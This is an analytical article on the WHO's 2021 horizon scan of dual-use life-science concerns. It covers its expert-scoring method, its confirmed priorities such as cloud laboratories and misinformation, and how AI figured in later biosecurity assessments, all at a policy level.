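# The WHO's 2021 horizon scan of emerging technologies and dual-use concerns

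## Dual-use research and why the WHO commissioned the scan

*Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns: a horizon scan for global public health*, a technical report by the World Health Organization (WHO), names 15 developments in the life sciences and related fields that could cause harm in the two decades after its publication. Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research in policy documents, dates the report to 22 October 2021. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, prepared it as a consultant, together with Kai Ilchmann, Soatiana Rajatonirina and Anna Laura Ross of the WHO.

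A horizon scan is a structured search for early signs of developments that may matter later. It identifies priorities for attention and does not make predictions. For the 2021 scan, an international group of experts from a range of disciplines settled on 15 priorities using the IDEA protocol, a four-step method for gathering expert judgements. The WHO followed it in 2022 with a separate companion scan, *Emerging trends and technologies*, which covers what will shape global health in general. That scan had different participants and produced its own list.

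### What the terms mean

Dual-use research is intended to be beneficial, but its results could also be used to do harm. The 2021 scan uses the term dual-use research of concern (DURC). CSER's *Emerging Technologies and Dual-Use Concerns*, a web page that reproduces the scan's introduction, defines DURC as life science research "intended for benefit but which might be misapplied to do harm".

The two definitions barely differ. Other documents use "of concern" to narrow the category. The WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022; hereafter the 2022 Framework), published a year after the scan, limits DURC to research that people could easily misapply with little or no modification. Sett (2024), in *Dual-use research of concern guidelines*, written for a consortium of virus collections, requires a direct route to misuse and a substantial threat with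 broad consequences. The scan's definition sets no threshold for ease of misuse or severity of harm, so readers who apply a stricter definition may well wonder why its list includes some entries.

Sett points out that the European Union's dual-use export regulation applies the term to any item with both civil and military uses, including software. This covers much more than research with viruses, and a laboratory can have duties under the regulation even if no one would call its work DURC.

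Biorisk is the risk of harm from accidents, inadvertent misuse or deliberate misuse in the life sciences. It covers both a technician catching an infection at work and deliberate attacks such as the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. The 2022 Framework bases biorisk management on biosafety (protection against accidental exposure or release), laboratory biosecurity (protection of materials and knowledge against theft or misuse) and the oversight of dual-use research. The WHO acknowledges that none of these terms has a universal definition and that some languages have a single word for biosafety and biosecurity.

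### Four experiments

Kemp and colleagues write in the scan's introduction that DURC has increased substantially over two decades, and they offer four examples.

The synthesis of poliovirus was the earliest of these cases to cause a public row in the United States. Eckard Wimmer, a virologist at Stony Brook in New York, announced in 2001 that his laboratory had built the virus's genetic sequence by chemical means, and *Science* published the work in 2002. Nobody had reported making a virus from scratch before. Wimmer, who had trained as an organic chemist, wanted to support his view that viruses are chemicals with a life cycle and are not alive. Critics said he had given bioterrorists a tool, and people took the charge seriously because the anthrax letters had been sent only a year earlier. Wimmer replied that his paper added no risk because others had already published the theoretical possibility.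 Many virologists feared that the uproar would lead the US government to restrict their research.

The WHO describes that case in an annex to the 2022 Framework, and the details matter as much as the dispute over the danger. The US Department of Defense funded the work, and no outside body reviewed its ethics before it began. The published paper did not discuss risks. Wimmer later wrote that his team had drafted a discussion of them and that the editors at *Science* had made them remove it. *Science* replied that the manuscript had gone through the usual peer review. The funder, the laboratory and the journal could each have raised the question of misuse, but apparently none of them saw it as their job.

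The mousepox case shows that dual-use concerns can arise from unexpected results. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice as pests reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent. Their proposal would have looked like pest control research to a reviewer. The virus does not threaten people, but the result concerned security experts because mousepox is related to the smallpox virus.

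In 2011 two teams, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, deliberately produced H5N1 avian influenza viruses that could spread between mammals. H5N1 had by then killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to find out whether that could change, and what people monitoring new strains should look for. Critics feared that such a virus might escape from a laboratory, and that the published papers might teach someone who meant harm how to make one. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to withhold details. The following March it supported publishing revised papers. Influenza researchers paused this line of work for about a year, and the WHO called a technical consultation in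 February 2012.

The horsepox work is the most recent of the four. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta synthesised the virus in 2016 and published their work in January 2018. An American drug company funded the research in the hope of a better smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is another relative of smallpox, which the WHO declared eradicated in 1980, and critics thought the paper weakened the assumption that an eradicated virus cannot return. They also doubted the benefit of the research, since smallpox vaccines already existed.

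### Wider than gain of function

Public debate about risky biology tends to focus on gain-of-function research, which the 2022 Framework defines as research that gives an organism new observable traits or enhances existing ones. Most of this work is harmless, and the WHO is concerned only about the experiments that researchers expect to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or both.

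The H5N1 experiments are of that kind. The mousepox experiment counts as gain of function only in the broad sense, since the virus became more virulent by accident and does not threaten people. The syntheses of poliovirus and horsepox do not count even in the broad sense, because Wimmer and Evans each re-created a virus that had evolved naturally and neither set out to make it stronger. So half of the scan's examples fall outside the category that gets most of the attention, and Kemp and colleagues say that dual-use issues arise "beyond experiments for gain of function". Sett lists gain of function as one example of DURC, along with loss-of-function experiments, which remove a property from a pathogen to see what it did. Loss-of-function experiments are inherently less risky and appear in more publications.

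The WHO defines dual-use research more broadly, and its reasons explain much of what is on the 2021 list. In practice, oversight has concentrated on the deliberate misuse of dangerous pathogens. This focus leaves out fields that involve no pathogens, such as neuroscience, which may help to treat Parkinson's disease and Alzheimer's disease but could also be used to manipulate how people think, move or behave. It also leaves out techniques that speed up work of every kind, such as genome editing, and neighbouring disciplines such as artificial intelligence, which helps to discover drugs but could also help to identify toxic molecules. Finally, it excludes harms other than illness or injury, such as the loss of privacy.

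The gap is clearest in rules that apply only to listed pathogens. In 2004, after the poliovirus affair, a committee of the US National Research Council identified seven types of experiments with microbes that deserved review before they began, and the US government later adopted policies for research with certain pathogens. But the WHO observed in 2022 that neither the 2012 US policy on dual-use research of concern nor the 2017 policy on potential pandemic pathogens would have covered Wimmer's experiment, because poliovirus was on neither list.

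If DURC is widened to include brain research, data science and automation, then a large part of modern biology has some dual-use potential, and no ministry or ethics committee can examine all of it. There is also no agreed way to weigh one case against another. Few existing assessment methods balance benefits against risks, according to the WHO, and the eventual uses of basic research may be impossible to foresee. The need to decide where to look first is probably the best argument for a horizon scan.

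### The WHO's mandate

The WHO had addressed the subject before. Its member states passed a resolution on chemical and biological weapons at the World Health Assembly in 1969. The WHO published a report on the health aspects of these weapons in 1970 and a second edition in 2004. In 2010 it turned from weapons to ordinary research and issued *Responsible life sciences research for global health security*. This guidance was based on research excellence, ethics, biosafety and laboratory biosecurity, and it covered only infectious agents and toxins. By 2020 that scope was too narrow, for the reasons just given.

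The formal authority for the wider scope came from the WHO's five-year strategy, the *Thirteenth General Programme of Work 2019–2023*. Member states agreed to it at the World Health Assembly in May 2018 (Health Policy Watch, *World Health Assembly Agrees On WHO Programme For Next 5 Years*). Kemp and colleagues quote two phrases from it. Under the first, the WHO is to take a leading role in new areas of science and in dealing with the problems they bring. Under the second, it is to monitor and give guidance on "developments at the frontier of new scientific disciplines". The strategy is mostly about health coverage, emergencies and healthier populations. The two phrases provide only a limited mandate for biosecurity work, but they do make the WHO responsible for watching new science before it causes problems.

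In 2020, the WHO's Science Division set up a Global Health Foresight function. According to WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*, the function is meant to help member states build horizon scanning into their health planning, both to prepare for change and to benefit sooner from emerging technologies. The 2021 scan applied this approach to the technologies' potential harms.

The Science Division also held three dialogues on dual-use research: with academies and science councils on 6 July, with journal editors and publishers on 28 July, and with research donors on 1 December. Much the same parties had let the poliovirus paper through without a discussion of its risks. The first dialogue was a video conference of only two hours, according to its agenda, WHO's *Dual use life science research DUR/C Dialogue with Academies and Councils* (2020). Ross, who headed the unit for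 emerging technologies, presented the foresight function and its links to dual-use work. The academies then discussed which of their past measures had succeeded, which had not and why, and what was most urgent. The WHO seems to have wanted to find out who was already doing what and where it could help.

Some issues from the dialogues are still unresolved. When the WHO brought publishers and editors together again on 30 September 2025, they discussed difficulties including differing definitions of dual-use research, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*.

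The scan was therefore part of a larger programme. The Pandora Report (2021), a biodefence newsletter, announced the scan a week after its publication and linked it to the guidance then in preparation, which became the 2022 Framework.

### What legal weight the report has

The scan advises governments but does not bind them. The Thirteenth General Programme distinguishes between kinds of normative product. Conventions and regulations need the approval of the Health Assembly or an equivalent body. One example is the International Health Regulations of 2005, which impose legal duties on the states that are party to them. Scientific and technical norms come from the Secretariat, the WHO's own staff, who draw on evidence and expert advice. The 2021 scan is also a Secretariat publication, but it is less prescriptive than a technical standard because it lists priorities and sets no requirements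 for laboratories to comply with.

This makes the scan weaker as a way to change what laboratories do, but it arguably also made the exercise possible. More than 190 member states would struggle to negotiate a list of things that might go wrong over twenty years, some of them speculative and some awkward for particular industries or armed forces.

Existing binding law in this area is mainly about weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of biological and chemical weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons outright, including their development and stockpiling, but has no mechanism for verifying that states comply. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges every state to keep such weapons and the materials for them from non-state groups. These agreements offer little help to a funder deciding whether to pay for another H5N1 study.

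## How the experts chose the fifteen priorities

The IDEA protocol is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a private judgement. The group then discusses the results, each expert gives a second private judgement, and the organisers combine the second judgements mathematically. The protocol is a recent version of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds.

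The introduction to the 2021 scan, which CSER reproduces, doesn't give the number of experts or the number of issues they considered. Tucker (2025) examined eight WHO foresight reports, including the 2021 scan, in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, and reports that the main stages of the series involved 20 to 30 experts. The 2022 scan is the best guide to further detail, because the same four people organised both exercises and the experts in both scored issues from 1 to 100 under the IDEA protocol. Its figures show how the WHO ran the method, but they don't describe the 2021 scan itself.

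Kemp had already led a similar exercise with Adam and other colleagues for the journal *eLife*. Their paper, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, describes its procedure more fully than the WHO describes its own, and they published every anonymised score sheet.

| | 2022 scan (WHO) | 2020 bioengineering scan (*eLife*) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the first scoring | 29 | 38 |
| Long list | 58 issues | 83 issues |
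| Shortlist | 27 issues | 41 issues |
| Experts in the discussion and second scoring | 16 | 25 |
| Final list | 15 issues | 20 issues |
| Scale | 1–100, for impact and plausibility | 0–1,000, for impact, plausibility and novelty |
| Discussion | Online forum, February 2021 | Workshop in Cambridge, October 2019 |

### Recruiting the experts

For the 2022 scan, the organisers asked people they knew to recommend others, a technique called snowballing, and found more names through a brief literature search. They screened candidates for a balance of discipline, region and gender, then invited 33, of whom 29 took part. Men and women were equally represented, six participants had a background in social science, and the invited group covered all six WHO regions. Everyone declared their interests, and the WHO judged none of them significant.

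Snowballing is quick, and it finds people whom a literature search would miss. But people tend to recommend those they know, so the group can reflect the organisers' network. Three of the 16 experts who finished the 2022 scan had been co-authors of the bioengineering scan. Two of the 15 entries also share titles with entries in earlier bioengineering scans: "genetically engineered phage therapy" was on the 2020 list and "microbiome-based therapies" on the 2017 list. Both may have returned because they still mattered, but the WHO had also given participants summaries of earlier scans, which made it easy for old entries to return. One alternative is an open online call for issues, which Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, suggest as a way to reach beyond the organisers' immediate peers.

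Because some experts dropped out, only 16 of the 29 took part in the final discussion and rescoring. Going by the affiliations the WHO lists, nine of them worked in Europe and none in Africa or Latin America. The regional balance the WHO describes is therefore that of the invited group, and a more European group chose the final 15 priorities. The participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia also dropped out of the bioengineering scan before its workshop.

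### Proposing issues

The WHO gave its experts a proposal template, a short training document on good judgement and a reading list. The WHO estimates that the experts consulted roughly 270 other people, although some of their networks may have overlapped. The experts submitted 68 proposals, and the organisers merged 16 overlapping ones into six, which left the long list of 58.

*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which reports the 2017 bioengineering scan, warns that very broad issues typically outscore specific ones because they cover a set of smaller issues. For the 2020 scan, Kemp and colleagues asked participants to pick one development within a general topic such as gain-of-function research, rather than the topic itself. The 2021 list includes particular technologies such as cloud laboratories alongside the continued lack of a global framework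 for DURC, a very broad issue that may owe some of its support to its breadth.

### One score for two questions

Each expert gave each issue a single score from 1 to 100 for both its impact and its plausibility. In the 2022 scan they also noted whether they had heard of the issue before. The organisers shared this with the group but left it out of the score, whereas the bioengineering scan included novelty. The WHO's choice favours long-standing problems. Experts had complained for years about the lack of a DURC framework, so it would probably have scored poorly on novelty.

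A single score per issue saves time when there are 58 issues to assess. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring each criterion separately but decided that the extra work would bring little benefit. They also wanted their results to be comparable with those of 2017. However, a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster can both score 50, and readers cannot tell from the score which is which. This is a serious drawback in a scan of dual-use concerns, where the worst outcomes may also be the least likely.

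In the bioengineering scan, the organisers secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Six of their nine proposals reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20, a much higher success rate than the other participants had. Two more devil's advocates argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. The WHO does not mention any such roles in its account of the 2022 scan.

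### Why the scores became z-scores

Experts differ in how generously they score and how much of the scale they use. If the organisers averaged the raw scores, the experts who spread their scores most widely would have the most influence. The organisers of the 2022 scan therefore converted every score into a z-score. They subtracted the expert's average from each score and divided the result by that expert's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the expert's scores vary.

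In an invented example, two experts score three issues. Expert A's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 40, and Expert B's average 55 with a standard deviation of 5.

| Issue | A's score | B's score | Average score | A's z-score | B's z-score | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 70 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Y | 50 | 60 | 55 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Z | 10 | 55 | 32.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

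X ranks first on raw averages because A's 40-point gaps outweigh B's 5-point gaps. Averaging z-scores instead puts Y first, because B's small differences then count as much as A's large ones.

Converting to z-scores is fair if A and B mean the same thing and only use the scale differently. It is less fair if B thought the three issues were almost equal, because it turns a slight preference into a strong one. Z-scores also discard the overall level of each expert's scores, so they can't show that an expert considers every issue on the list grave. A high average means only that the experts rated an issue above others on the list. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* used ranks instead, which would also put Y first in this example but ignore the size of the gaps between scores.

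The organisers of the 2022 scan put the issues in order of average z-score and kept the top 27.

### Discussion and rescoring

The WHO held the discussion in an online forum from 8 to 27 February 2021, mainly because of the pandemic. The discussion included two two-hour meetings, and the WHO asked participants to attend at least one and to comment on at least half of the issues. An online forum can reduce the influence of forceful personalities, but the WHO concedes that it also lacks the body language and easy exchange of an in-person meeting.

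Participants also had to research at least two issues that they had not proposed. According to the WHO, this meant that the proposer and at least two other people had looked into each issue. Two additional people for each of the 27 issues would require 54 reviews. Twenty-nine people could have done this with two reviews each, but 16 people would have had to do an average of more than three. Unless they did well over the minimum, some issues probably got less scrutiny than the WHO intended.

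The experts then scored the shortlist again, and the organisers calculated new z-scores. They cut the list by about half and merged four issues into two. The participants agreed to stop at 15 so that each issue could get a proper analysis. This cutoff was practical, and the next issue may have been almost as strong as the last one included.

The bioengineering scan shows how much this stage can change the ranking. Eleven of its final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first scoring. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation changed people's minds. It probably did, but 13 of the 38 original scorers were absent from the second round, and their absence may explain some of the movement.

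### Sorted by time, not by importance

The 2021 scan's 15 priorities are sorted by timeframe, so it is misleading to call them "ranked". Sett describes the list this way, and an article in Research Professional News, *As concerns grow over bioweapons, there is a need for more scrutiny*, cites a warning from it about the next five years. The 2022 scan also published its priorities in three groups: under five years, five to ten years, and ten years or more. Its organisers used rankings to shorten their lists, but the WHO explains that ordering the published list by score would have given an undue sense of certainty and precision. The experts expected the issues in the earliest group soon, but those issues may matter less than the ones in the last group.

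Participants in the 2022 scan set the timeframes by consensus, whereas the rest of the method relies on private scores so that nobody has to defer to the group. Consensus is quick and produces a tidy table, but it hides disagreement and gives confident speakers more influence. The WHO calls the timeframes indicative and says that many of the issues were already relevant. The timeframes also go out of date. The first five years covered by the 2021 scan, counted from publication, ended in October 2026.

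### A score of 1 and a score of 99

The lack of a global DURC framework is on the list even though the experts appear to have disagreed widely about it. A reader of the 2021 scan has pointed out that its scores appear to run from about 1 to 99, almost the full scale.

The IDEA protocol does not require experts to agree. They hold a discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings about wording, as *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* explains for a study of African wildlife that used the protocol. In that study, the uncertainty around the average score fell after discussion for 85% of the animal scores and 88% of the plant scores, but some disagreement remained, as the researchers had expected.

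A range shows little about how the disagreement was distributed. Suppose 16 experts score an issue and their scores range from 1 to 99. If one gives it 1, one gives it 99 and the other 14 give it 80, the average is about 76 and all but one of the experts roughly agree. If eight give it 1 and eight give it 99, the average is 50 and the group is split in two.

The range of scores also doesn't show what the experts disagreed about. An expert might have given a low score because they doubted that a global framework would prevent much harm, or because it seemed odd to rate the plausibility of a gap that already exists. Readers can't tell these reasons apart because a single score covered both criteria.

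Other studies make more use of disagreement among experts. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, in which 42 experts scored 163 research ideas, reports the level of agreement alongside each idea's score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol and focuses discussion on the estimates where experts differ most.

### How well the method performs

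The WHO says that the IDEA protocol has done better than other foresight techniques, but most of the evidence for this comes from tasks unlike a horizon scan. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who develop the protocol, reports that it has helped groups to predict accurately which research findings will replicate. According to Kemp and colleagues, early studies also found that it did well against prediction markets. Researchers can check such predictions within a few years. "Impact and plausibility" over two decades is much harder to check, and no event could prove a score of 70 right or wrong.

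Experts in the scans also give only a single number, which leaves out part of what makes the protocol work. In its usual form, they give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, which *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* lists among the techniques for reducing overconfidence. Kemp and colleagues decided against uncertainty estimates, arguing that experts are poor at judging their own uncertainty. This is true, but the protocol includes bounds for the same reason.

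*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that the standard use of IDEA combines experts' scores as if their judgements were independent. Experts who know one another and have read the same background material are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper also criticises the common practice of weighting experts by their performance on test questions, which often gives one expert all the weight. The 2022 scan avoided that problem by using plain averages, but it did not require its experts to show any skill at forecasting.

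Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-range Delphi exercise on the health sector, which found the exercise accurate on 14 of 18 issues. They also credit conservation scans with spotting microplastics and other issues about six years before the public noticed them. These results are encouraging, but they cover only issues the experts listed, not the important ones they may have missed. A scan's results also depend heavily on who takes part. The 2020 bioengineering list differed substantially from the 2017 one after half the participants had changed, although the definition of the field had also widened and the science had advanced.

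Tucker makes a more political objection, arguing that the exercises help the WHO to support positions it already holds. The WHO names its experts and their affiliations, which lends its reports authority, but outsiders cannot see which ideas the experts proposed and which were dropped. This is one researcher's interpretation of published documents, made without access to the discussions, so it does not establish that the WHO steered the choice. The suspicion would be easier to test if the WHO published the discarded issues and the scores.

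### Reporting standards

The WHO apparently had no reporting standard to follow when it published the 2021 scan. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) offer what they believe is the first checklist for horizon scans in health care. It has 35 items, 28 of them mandatory, including how the scanners selected issues, the limits of the process, who funded the scan, and which data are public. They tried it on 17 reports from their own centre, the UK's national horizon scanning body, and 20 of the 35 items scored below 50%. None of the reports gave details of a registered protocol.

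The checklist is still a prototype, and its developers plan to test it with outside experts. The OECD, in *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, drew on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and also sees a need for robust standards. The checklist is designed for scans of medical technologies, so some items, such as the risk of bias in clinical studies, would be poorly suited to a scan of dual-use concerns. It has no item specifically on how far the experts' scores diverged.

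## The fifteen priorities and the place of AI among them

Works that quote or cite the 2021 scan confirm the titles of two of its fifteen priorities: safety by design in dual-use research projects, and the continued lack of a global framework for DURC (dual-use research of concern). They also confirm the subjects of three further concerns: research on SARS-CoV-2 (the virus that causes COVID-19), cloud laboratories, and misinformation and disinformation. Only the warning about SARS-CoV-2 comes with a timeframe.

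| Timeframe, where quoted | Priority or concern | What the experts had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Research on SARS-CoV-2 | New funding may lead to more virulent strains as well as better countermeasures |
| – | Cloud laboratories | More people may gain access to biotechnology |
| – | Misinformation and disinformation | False claims can affect dual-use research and technologies |
| – | Safety by design in dual-use research projects | An early look at benefits and risks may expose pitfalls in a project |
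| – | Continued lack of a global framework for DURC | Rules remain fragmented among countries and institutions |

None of the five is about artificial intelligence as such, but AI is relevant to cloud laboratories and misinformation, and by 2025 the United Nations was discussing it in connection with both.

### Research on SARS-CoV-2

During the pandemic, governments and funders put billions into virus research. According to Research Professional News, the WHO warned in the 2021 scan that over the next five years this "influx of funding" might lead to better countermeasures against the virus, but also to "the discovery of more virulent strains".

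The same work can produce both benefit and harm, as with the H5N1 experiments. That dispute was about two particular experiments, while this warning is about funding for a whole field that was growing quickly. No single project in the field may look alarming, so a reviewer who checks proposals one at a time could approve all of them without noticing that the total risk had gone up.

The short timeframe makes sense because the research was already being funded when the experts met, and grants tend to produce results within a few years. Those five years are now over, but it is hard to say whether the warning was right, because "may" is compatible with any outcome and "discovery" could refer to a strain found in a patient or one that arose in a laboratory. The entry therefore can't be used to show that the experts had good or bad judgement.

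### Cloud laboratories

A customer of a cloud laboratory sends instructions over the internet, automated equipment runs the experiment, and the customer receives the data. The customer does not need to own the equipment or know how to operate it.

The benefit and the feared harm of cloud laboratories both come from wider access. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact*, describes them as one of the new facilities that give scientists easier and cheaper access to tools. In a passage about newcomers to synthetic biology, including companies and amateur groups, the WHO's 2022 Framework cites the 2021 scan for the point that cloud laboratories could open biotechnology to more people. Open-source information, shared materials and cheap tools had already made it possible for amateurs to take up the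 field.

The WHO is concerned that oversight has to reach more kinds of people when many countries and scientific institutions have no structures for governing biorisks. A university researcher usually has an employer, a funder and perhaps a biosafety committee, any of whom can ask what an experiment is for, but a customer of a cloud laboratory may have none of these. The WHO does not suggest that amateurs are dangerous.

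Cloud laboratories could instead lower the risk, because their operators receive every order in writing and could check both the customer and the experiment, which nobody can do for work in a private garage. Whether wider access raises the risk therefore depends largely on what operators check. The United Nations cites a 2024 commentary from RAND, an American research institute, whose title calls for standard biosecurity measures at cloud laboratories, so its authors presumably did not think the existing checks were uniform.

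It also depends on how much skill the machines replace. The WHO observes that "de-skilling", in which a task comes to need less expertise, has gone further in some areas of biotechnology than in others. A cloud laboratory removes manual work only from the procedures its equipment can run. The customer must still know what to order and how to recognise a failed result.

### Misinformation and disinformation

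Misinformation is false information that people may spread in good faith, while disinformation is false information that people spread to deceive. Both seem out of place in a list of dual-use concerns because spreading rumours is not a form of research.

In its 2022 Framework, the WHO cites the 2021 scan when it states that misinformation and disinformation can directly affect dual-use research and technologies, and adds that people may misinterpret or mischaracterise scientific work. For example, someone might present a laboratory's defensive research as a weapons programme, or an early result as proof that a treatment works. The research can then do harm even though nobody has misused the materials or methods.

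Most of what the WHO writes on the subject is about what it calls infodemics, a larger problem in which an overwhelming amount of information, some of it false, accompanies an emergency. Infodemics can lead people to stigmatise others, try treatments that no health authority recommends, or lose trust in health workers. According to the WHO, their effects on behaviour may have made public health policies less effective during the COVID-19 pandemic. The same digital channels can also quickly supply information that people lack.

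The WHO attributes public confusion to falsehoods, but also to too much information, unsettled science and a shortage of reliable advice. This matters for dual-use research because scientists often disagree about the risk of an experiment, as they did over H5N1. Such disputes can confuse people even when no one has misled them.

Misinformation is also on the WHO's 2022 list, as "addressing misinformation and disinformation". The pandemic was probably one reason both groups of experts included it.

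### How much the experts made of AI

AI can contribute to biological risk by helping people design molecules or organisms, by planning and running experiments, and by producing false content. None of the five confirmed concerns is about biological design. Cloud laboratories automate experiments, and misinformation includes false content, but neither concern depends on AI. A person can write the instructions for a cloud laboratory, and people spread many false claims about COVID-19 without using language models.

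The introduction that CSER reproduces does not mention AI either. Kemp and his co-authors refer to "transformative developments in a wide range of fields", but all four of their examples of DURC are experiments with viruses. This suggests that AI was not central to the exercise, though one of the other priorities on the list may deal with it.

The idea was already available to the experts. In 2020, O'Brien and Nelson published a paper in *Health Security* on assessing the risks from the convergence of AI and biotechnology, and the WHO includes it in the 2022 Framework's list of documents for identifying or managing dual-use research. But the experts could not have had experience of chatbots in general use, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 13 months after the scan came out.

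AI has a clearer place in the 2022 Framework, which covers neighbouring disciplines as well as the life sciences. In it, the WHO asks readers to consider the dual-use potential of AI itself and gives the example of information warfare, in which software produces and spreads fake text and video.

That example is close to the scan's concern about misinformation. However, the WHO cites the scan to support its statements on cloud laboratories and misinformation, but not its statement on AI-made content, so the link between AI and false content appears to have been added in 2022.

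### Machine learning for antibiotics in the 2022 scan

The 2022 scan has two entries on AI: machine learning for antibiotic discovery, and AI-assisted systems to support clinical reasoning. The experts expected the first to become prominent within five years.

The WHO illustrates the promise with two results. Deep-learning algorithms based on chemical libraries had helped researchers discover effective antibacterial molecules that differed in structure from known ones. Other machine-learning tools had predicted which drug combinations would work best in a pathogen's particular environment. Such tools could speed up the search for candidate antibiotics and simulate how they perform in different conditions before anyone tests them.

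The WHO also has reservations, all of them practical. After finding a molecule, developers must still turn it into a usable drug and put it through clinical trials, which is slow and expensive. New antibiotics also earn developers little money, so too few reach patients, and a better search method does not change that. The WHO concludes that machine learning is encouraging but not a cure-all, and recommends basic research to build discovery platforms that scientists could adapt to other pandemics and major diseases.

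The entry does not mention misuse, such as the search for toxic molecules that the WHO mentions in the 2022 Framework. The omission is understandable, because the organisers of the 2022 scan had asked the experts what would shape global health, and antibiotic resistance is a major threat. Still, a health ministry that read only this scan would find a good argument for funding discovery platforms and no hint that they might need oversight. The WHO's foresight work as a whole also tends to treat AI as a set of specific health applications with technical limits and ethical problems, and rarely describes it as human-like or as a danger to humanity.

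### Assessments from 2025

By July 2025 the United Nations was giving AI a much larger place in its discussion of biological risk. The Secretary-General's report covers science and technology relevant to weapons, from drones to satellites, and its passage on biology raises several concerns.

One concerns biological design tools, AI systems that help scientists design proteins and other biomolecules and speed up drug discovery. The United Nations warns that these tools may allow people to develop agents that evade existing safeguards, especially export controls, which generally rely on lists of known agents and equipment and so may not cover new ones. The WHO found the same weakness in the American policies that would have missed the poliovirus experiment.

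According to the United Nations, large language models and other AI tools may help people obtain information and materials relevant to biological weapons, and AI may reduce the training and skill that such work requires. Design tools are probably most useful to people who already know a good deal of biology, whereas a chatbot could also help a beginner. The United Nations adds that AI may help spread disinformation during pandemics, which relates to one of the 2021 scan's concerns.

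The report also discusses AI and laboratory automation together in relation to chemistry. Language models can increasingly plan a synthesis, design experiments, carry out automated synthesis and analyse the results, and can combine these tasks. This makes the limits of cloud laboratories described above less reassuring, because customers need less expertise if a model can help them decide what to order and interpret the results. The same abilities also have a protective use, since better prediction of chemical properties could help inspectors trace the origin of a substance.

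The United Nations writes that AI "may" or "could" do most of these things, but does not estimate how much AI raises the risk. It reports that companies developing language models have begun preliminary assessments, and cites two studies from January 2024 without giving their results. One is OpenAI's work on an early warning system for biological threats created with the help of language models. The other is a red-team study by RAND, in which participants played the part of attackers. Both studies are nearly three years old, so they cannot show what current models can do.

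The report mentions that national AI safety institutes in some countries have made similar assessments, which pointed to a need for more government attention. It does not name the institutes or give their figures. It is therefore good evidence that AI had become a mainstream concern in international security by 2025, but weak evidence of how large the danger is.

Other publications from that year differ in how firmly they make the point. *Emerging technologies transforming the future of global biosecurity* states without qualification in its introduction that the convergence of AI and synthetic biology expands the potential for malicious use, while the United Nations is more tentative. The review also says more about defence, presenting AI and synthetic biology as ways to detect threats, monitor outbreaks as they happen and develop vaccines quickly. These positions are compatible because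 a technology can help both attackers and defenders, but neither publication establishes which side gains more.

The answer depends largely on what currently prevents people from causing harm. If the main obstacle is knowledge, a model that explains biology well removes much of it. If the obstacle is practical skill or access to materials, written advice helps less, and automation and suppliers' checks matter more. A study that scores written plans can only test how much a model helps with knowledge. The WHO similarly cautioned in 2022 that not every potential advance becomes a reality.

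AI has since come up in the WHO's own discussions of dual-use research. The WHO listed AI and gaps in awareness among the challenges raised at the September 2025 meeting with publishers and editors.

### How the technological concerns have aged

Cloud laboratories were a good choice. Less than four years after the scan, the United Nations described them as a service that scientists already use, and raised much the same concern as the experts had. This confirms that access has widened, but the United Nations reports no case of misuse.

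Misinformation has also remained a concern. In 2021 the problem was how fast people could share false claims, and by 2025 it included how easily software could produce them. A government that had improved its public communication in response to the scan would have been better prepared for both.

AI tools for biological design are the most likely omission. The United Nations treats them as a prominent risk, but none of the confirmed concerns from 2021 covers them. If the remaining entries do not cover them either, the experts missed a development that drew international attention within four years, although the scan was meant to cover twenty. The mistake would be understandable, but serious for any government that used the list to decide which technologies to watch.

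## What the scan asked of governance and what followed

Two of the confirmed priorities in the 2021 scan concern the governance of research. One is safety by design, which research teams and their institutions can adopt. The other is the continued lack of a global framework for dual-use research of concern (DURC), which only governments and international bodies can remedy.

The scan called for only modest action. In the 2022 Framework, the WHO describes it as a way to find areas of dual-use research to monitor, and says its 15 priorities "merit close attention". The introduction that CSER reproduces mentions one concrete measure, a new guidance framework on the responsible use of the life sciences, which the WHO was already writing.

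### Weighing risks before the work begins

Safety by design means weighing a project's benefits and risks early enough to change the project. Before an experiment starts, a team can easily switch to a safer organism or method. Afterward, the only choices are to publish, cut or withhold the results, as the journals found with the H5N1 papers. Sett observes that dual-use questions often come up only at publication.

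One tool for asking them sooner is the Dual-Use Quickscan, an anonymous online questionnaire from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. It has 15 questions about the biological agent, the knowledge and technology involved, and the consequences of misuse. Sett advises researchers to repeat it regularly, because the result describes a project only as it stands that day. The questionnaire is for people who work with microorganisms, so it would be of little use to a neuroscientist.

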